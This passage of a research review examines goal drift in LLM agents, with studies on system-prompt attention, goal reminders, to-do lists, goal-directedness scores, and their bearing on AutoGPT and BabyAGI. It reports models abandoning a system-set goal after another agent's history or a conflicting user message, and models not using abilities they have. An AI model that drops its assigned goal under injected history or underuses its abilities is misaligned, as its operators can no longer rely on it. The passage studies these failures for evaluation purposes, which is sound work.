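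Li and colleagues studied the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In one part of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the weight on the system prompt stayed nearly level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The system prompt lost both attention and influence, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The researchers' attempted remedy is better evidence that attention affects how well a model follows instructions. They increased the model's attention to the system prompt by replacing the prompt's share, π, with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If the prompt had 25% of the attention and *k* was 0.5, its share would rise to √0.25, or 50%. With this change, the chatbot followed its instructions better, though the original drift could still have had another cause. Smaller values of *k*, which increase attention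 to the prompt further, also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

A model's ability to resist conflicting instructions doesn't seem to reliably predict whether it will correct a mistake inherited from another agent's history. Menon and colleagues gave agents a profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept the system goal in every run, and Qwen3 was next best, but Qwen3 was also among the models most easily misled by another agent's history. Gemini showed the opposite pattern. It usually obeyed the user's message, but it reliably switched goals when the researchers rewrote the system prompt.

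Some apparent drift was also due to unclear wording. GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to its goal after a takeover when a sentence said that the budget included shares the agent already held, but it no longer did so when Menon and colleagues removed that sentence. Removing it had little or no effect on most other models.

Experiments on memory give a different explanation for looping. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested the effects of deleting parts of a coding agent's history. In every run with all its tool output and reasoning deleted, an agent called Trae requested the same directory listing until it reached the step limit. The deletions did not include its instructions, so it presumably still had the task.

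Partial deletion could also cause loops. When the researchers immediately deleted half the tokens of Trae's tool output, 67 of its runs looped, compared with 2 to 5 when they deleted nothing. Only eight looped when they deleted the same proportion by removing whole turns. Fragments of output may have been worse than missing turns, perhaps because the agent kept trying to get a readable copy. A second agent, Mini-SWE-agent, still solved two tasks with all its output and reasoning deleted, so losing history didn't affect every agent the same way.

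These results support the earlier suggestion that AutoGPT could repeat a step after a long file pushed recent messages out of its prompt.

### Restating the goal

A simple remedy for drift is to repeat the instruction. When Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages, the chatbot followed its instructions better, especially in later rounds. Forcing the model's attention to the original prompt worked better than repetition in early rounds and used no extra space in the context window.

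*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested goal reminders in simulated customer-service conversations. Models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and in some runs the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift as the difference between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for goal-consistent behaviour.

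| Model | Drift without reminders | Drift with reminders | Change in drift | Quality score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 → 3.42 |

Another OpenAI model, o1, gave the quality scores. Reminders apparently helped, but by how much is uncertain because the paper's results don't fully agree. A second table shows much lower drift and much higher quality throughout, with drift falling by 31% for the smaller LLaMA model. GPT-4.1 is also a debatable standard, since a model can word a reply differently from GPT-4.1 and still pursue the same goal.

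Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They fitted a line relating the change in drift from one turn to the next to its current level *D*:

change in drift = *a* + *bD*

The stable level, where the change is zero, is −*a* ÷ *b*. For the smaller LLaMA model, it was 29.2 ÷ 1.432 = 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For the larger one, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, contrary to the general claim.

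The researchers interpret the negative values of *b* as a force pulling the model back to its goal, but random variation is a simpler explanation. If drift varied randomly around a fixed average, with no connection between turns, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be close to −1, as several of the fitted values are. The results are evidence against rapid, continuous growth in drift during these short conversations, but they don't show that anything was actively correcting the models.

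BabyAGI and AutoGPT had the remedy built in from the start, since they repeated their goals in every prompt used to choose the next step. The experiments suggest that this probably helped, but that repetition is not enough, because the agents in the trading simulation also had their goal available throughout.

### Adding and removing a task list

Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, reports a direct test of the other main part of BabyAGI's design. The agent wrote programs to solve logic and scheduling puzzles. Szeider ran it with and without a tool for keeping a to-do list, an idea the paper credits to BabyAGI. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and each version tried 40 puzzles three times:

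| Puzzles | Solved without a list | Solved with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy ones | 59 of 60 runs | 60 of 60 runs |
| 20 hard ones | 52 of 60 runs | 45 of 60 runs |

On the easy puzzles, the list almost tripled the average number of tokens, from 15,000 to 44,000, and added one success. On the hard ones, it improved results on three puzzles and worsened them on five. Three of those five went from three successes to none, which accounts for most of the loss. With so few puzzles, the overall decline could be due to chance, but the test doesn't support the idea that a list generally helps.

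In the most demanding scheduling puzzle, the agent used about 750,000 tokens without the list and solved it every time. With the list, it used about 180,000 and failed every time. It may have worked through its items and stopped too early, though the token totals aren't enough to confirm this. The test measured success and did not measure drift, and most of the puzzles were so short that the agent had little chance to forget its goal. The model also controlled the list, whereas BabyAGI's scaffold used its list to choose the next task.

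Stored plans had better results in a robot experiment. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compared four versions of an agent in simulation: one with no explicit plan, one with a temporary plan, one with a stored plan, and one whose scaffold made each action depend on the stored plan. It attributes much of the improvement to storing and enforcing the plan, especially for open models on long tasks. This fits the distinction between a list that only serves as a reminder and one that limits what the model can do.

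The timing of an item's removal from the list also matters. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores intentions for later. Discarding unfinished intentions after each event lowered its score by about two points with both models tested. Keeping one-off intentions after the agent had acted on them led to more unnecessary actions. BabyAGI removed each task from its list, but the model could propose it again a few cycles later.

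### Separating effort from ability

An agent can fail because it can't do the task or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second possibility. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

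In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement had a random error, so it needed several for a good estimate. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, then used the results to simulate the tower it should have been able to build.

Suppose random choices produce a 15-centimetre tower on average, a model's measuring ability should let it build one of 17.5 centimetres, and the model builds one of 16.5 centimetres. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

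Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with each number of blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Prompt length didn't explain the decline.

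Changing the words around the goal had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when its prompt encouraged it to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities should have allowed.

The experiment also shows how looping can be mistaken for persistence. Weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block repeatedly, which raised their average number of measurements but did not reflect greater effort to be accurate. The researchers compared medians to limit the influence of such runs.

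This method could help settle disputes about whether a weak model or a weak goal caused a failure, but it requires a task that divides neatly into parts. It also assumes that the model can identify how the parts fit together. Most of the tasks were short, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a goal would persist over hundreds of steps.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about confusing inability with a lack of purpose. It also reports that its agent performed well when changes to the environment left the task equally difficult, but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The first result is mild evidence against Constantin's worry that a model's goal would not survive a change in how the world is presented. The second suggests that some new text can still distract the agent.

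### How far the results apply to the 2023 agents

The GPT-3.5 model tested by Li and colleagues is the closest in age to the models AutoGPT and BabyAGI used, and it drifted within eight rounds of conversation. The models in the trading simulations were newer, and some had far more training in using tools. If Qwen3 could follow an old history instead of a new goal, a 2023 model could plausibly have done so too. GPT-5.1's good results are almost no evidence of how GPT-3.5 would have behaved.

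The prompts also differed greatly in length. AutoGPT's default prompt had room for about 3,000 tokens, so it never contained a 90,000-token history of bad behavior for the model to copy. The model could still copy a plan from the previous turn, as it did in the portfolio and flower runs. BabyAGI had even less history to imitate, since its execution prompt contained only the names of earlier tasks. Imitation is therefore a more plausible explanation for AutoGPT's repeated plans than for BabyAGI's repeated tasks, which were more likely caused by missing information.

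Most 2023 agents were distracted by web pages, their own plans and the subtasks they had created, not by emails designed to redirect them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a definition of goal drift that fits these agents better: a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal and leads to actions that are reasonable locally but unproductive. AutoGPT's search for appetisers that were easy to make in advance is a good example. The trading simulation also includes a temporary goal, but its prompt specifies when that goal ends, whereas AutoGPT had to decide this for itself.

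Tests that set system prompts against user messages are harder to apply to AutoGPT, because it labeled both its goals and the results of its commands "system".

The trading agents also always had a clear right action and could invest more money at the next step. An agent told to "increase net worth" had no comparably clear next step. Even a model that showed no goal drift in the Apex Capital experiment could have kept AutoGPT running indefinitely on that goal without departing from it.
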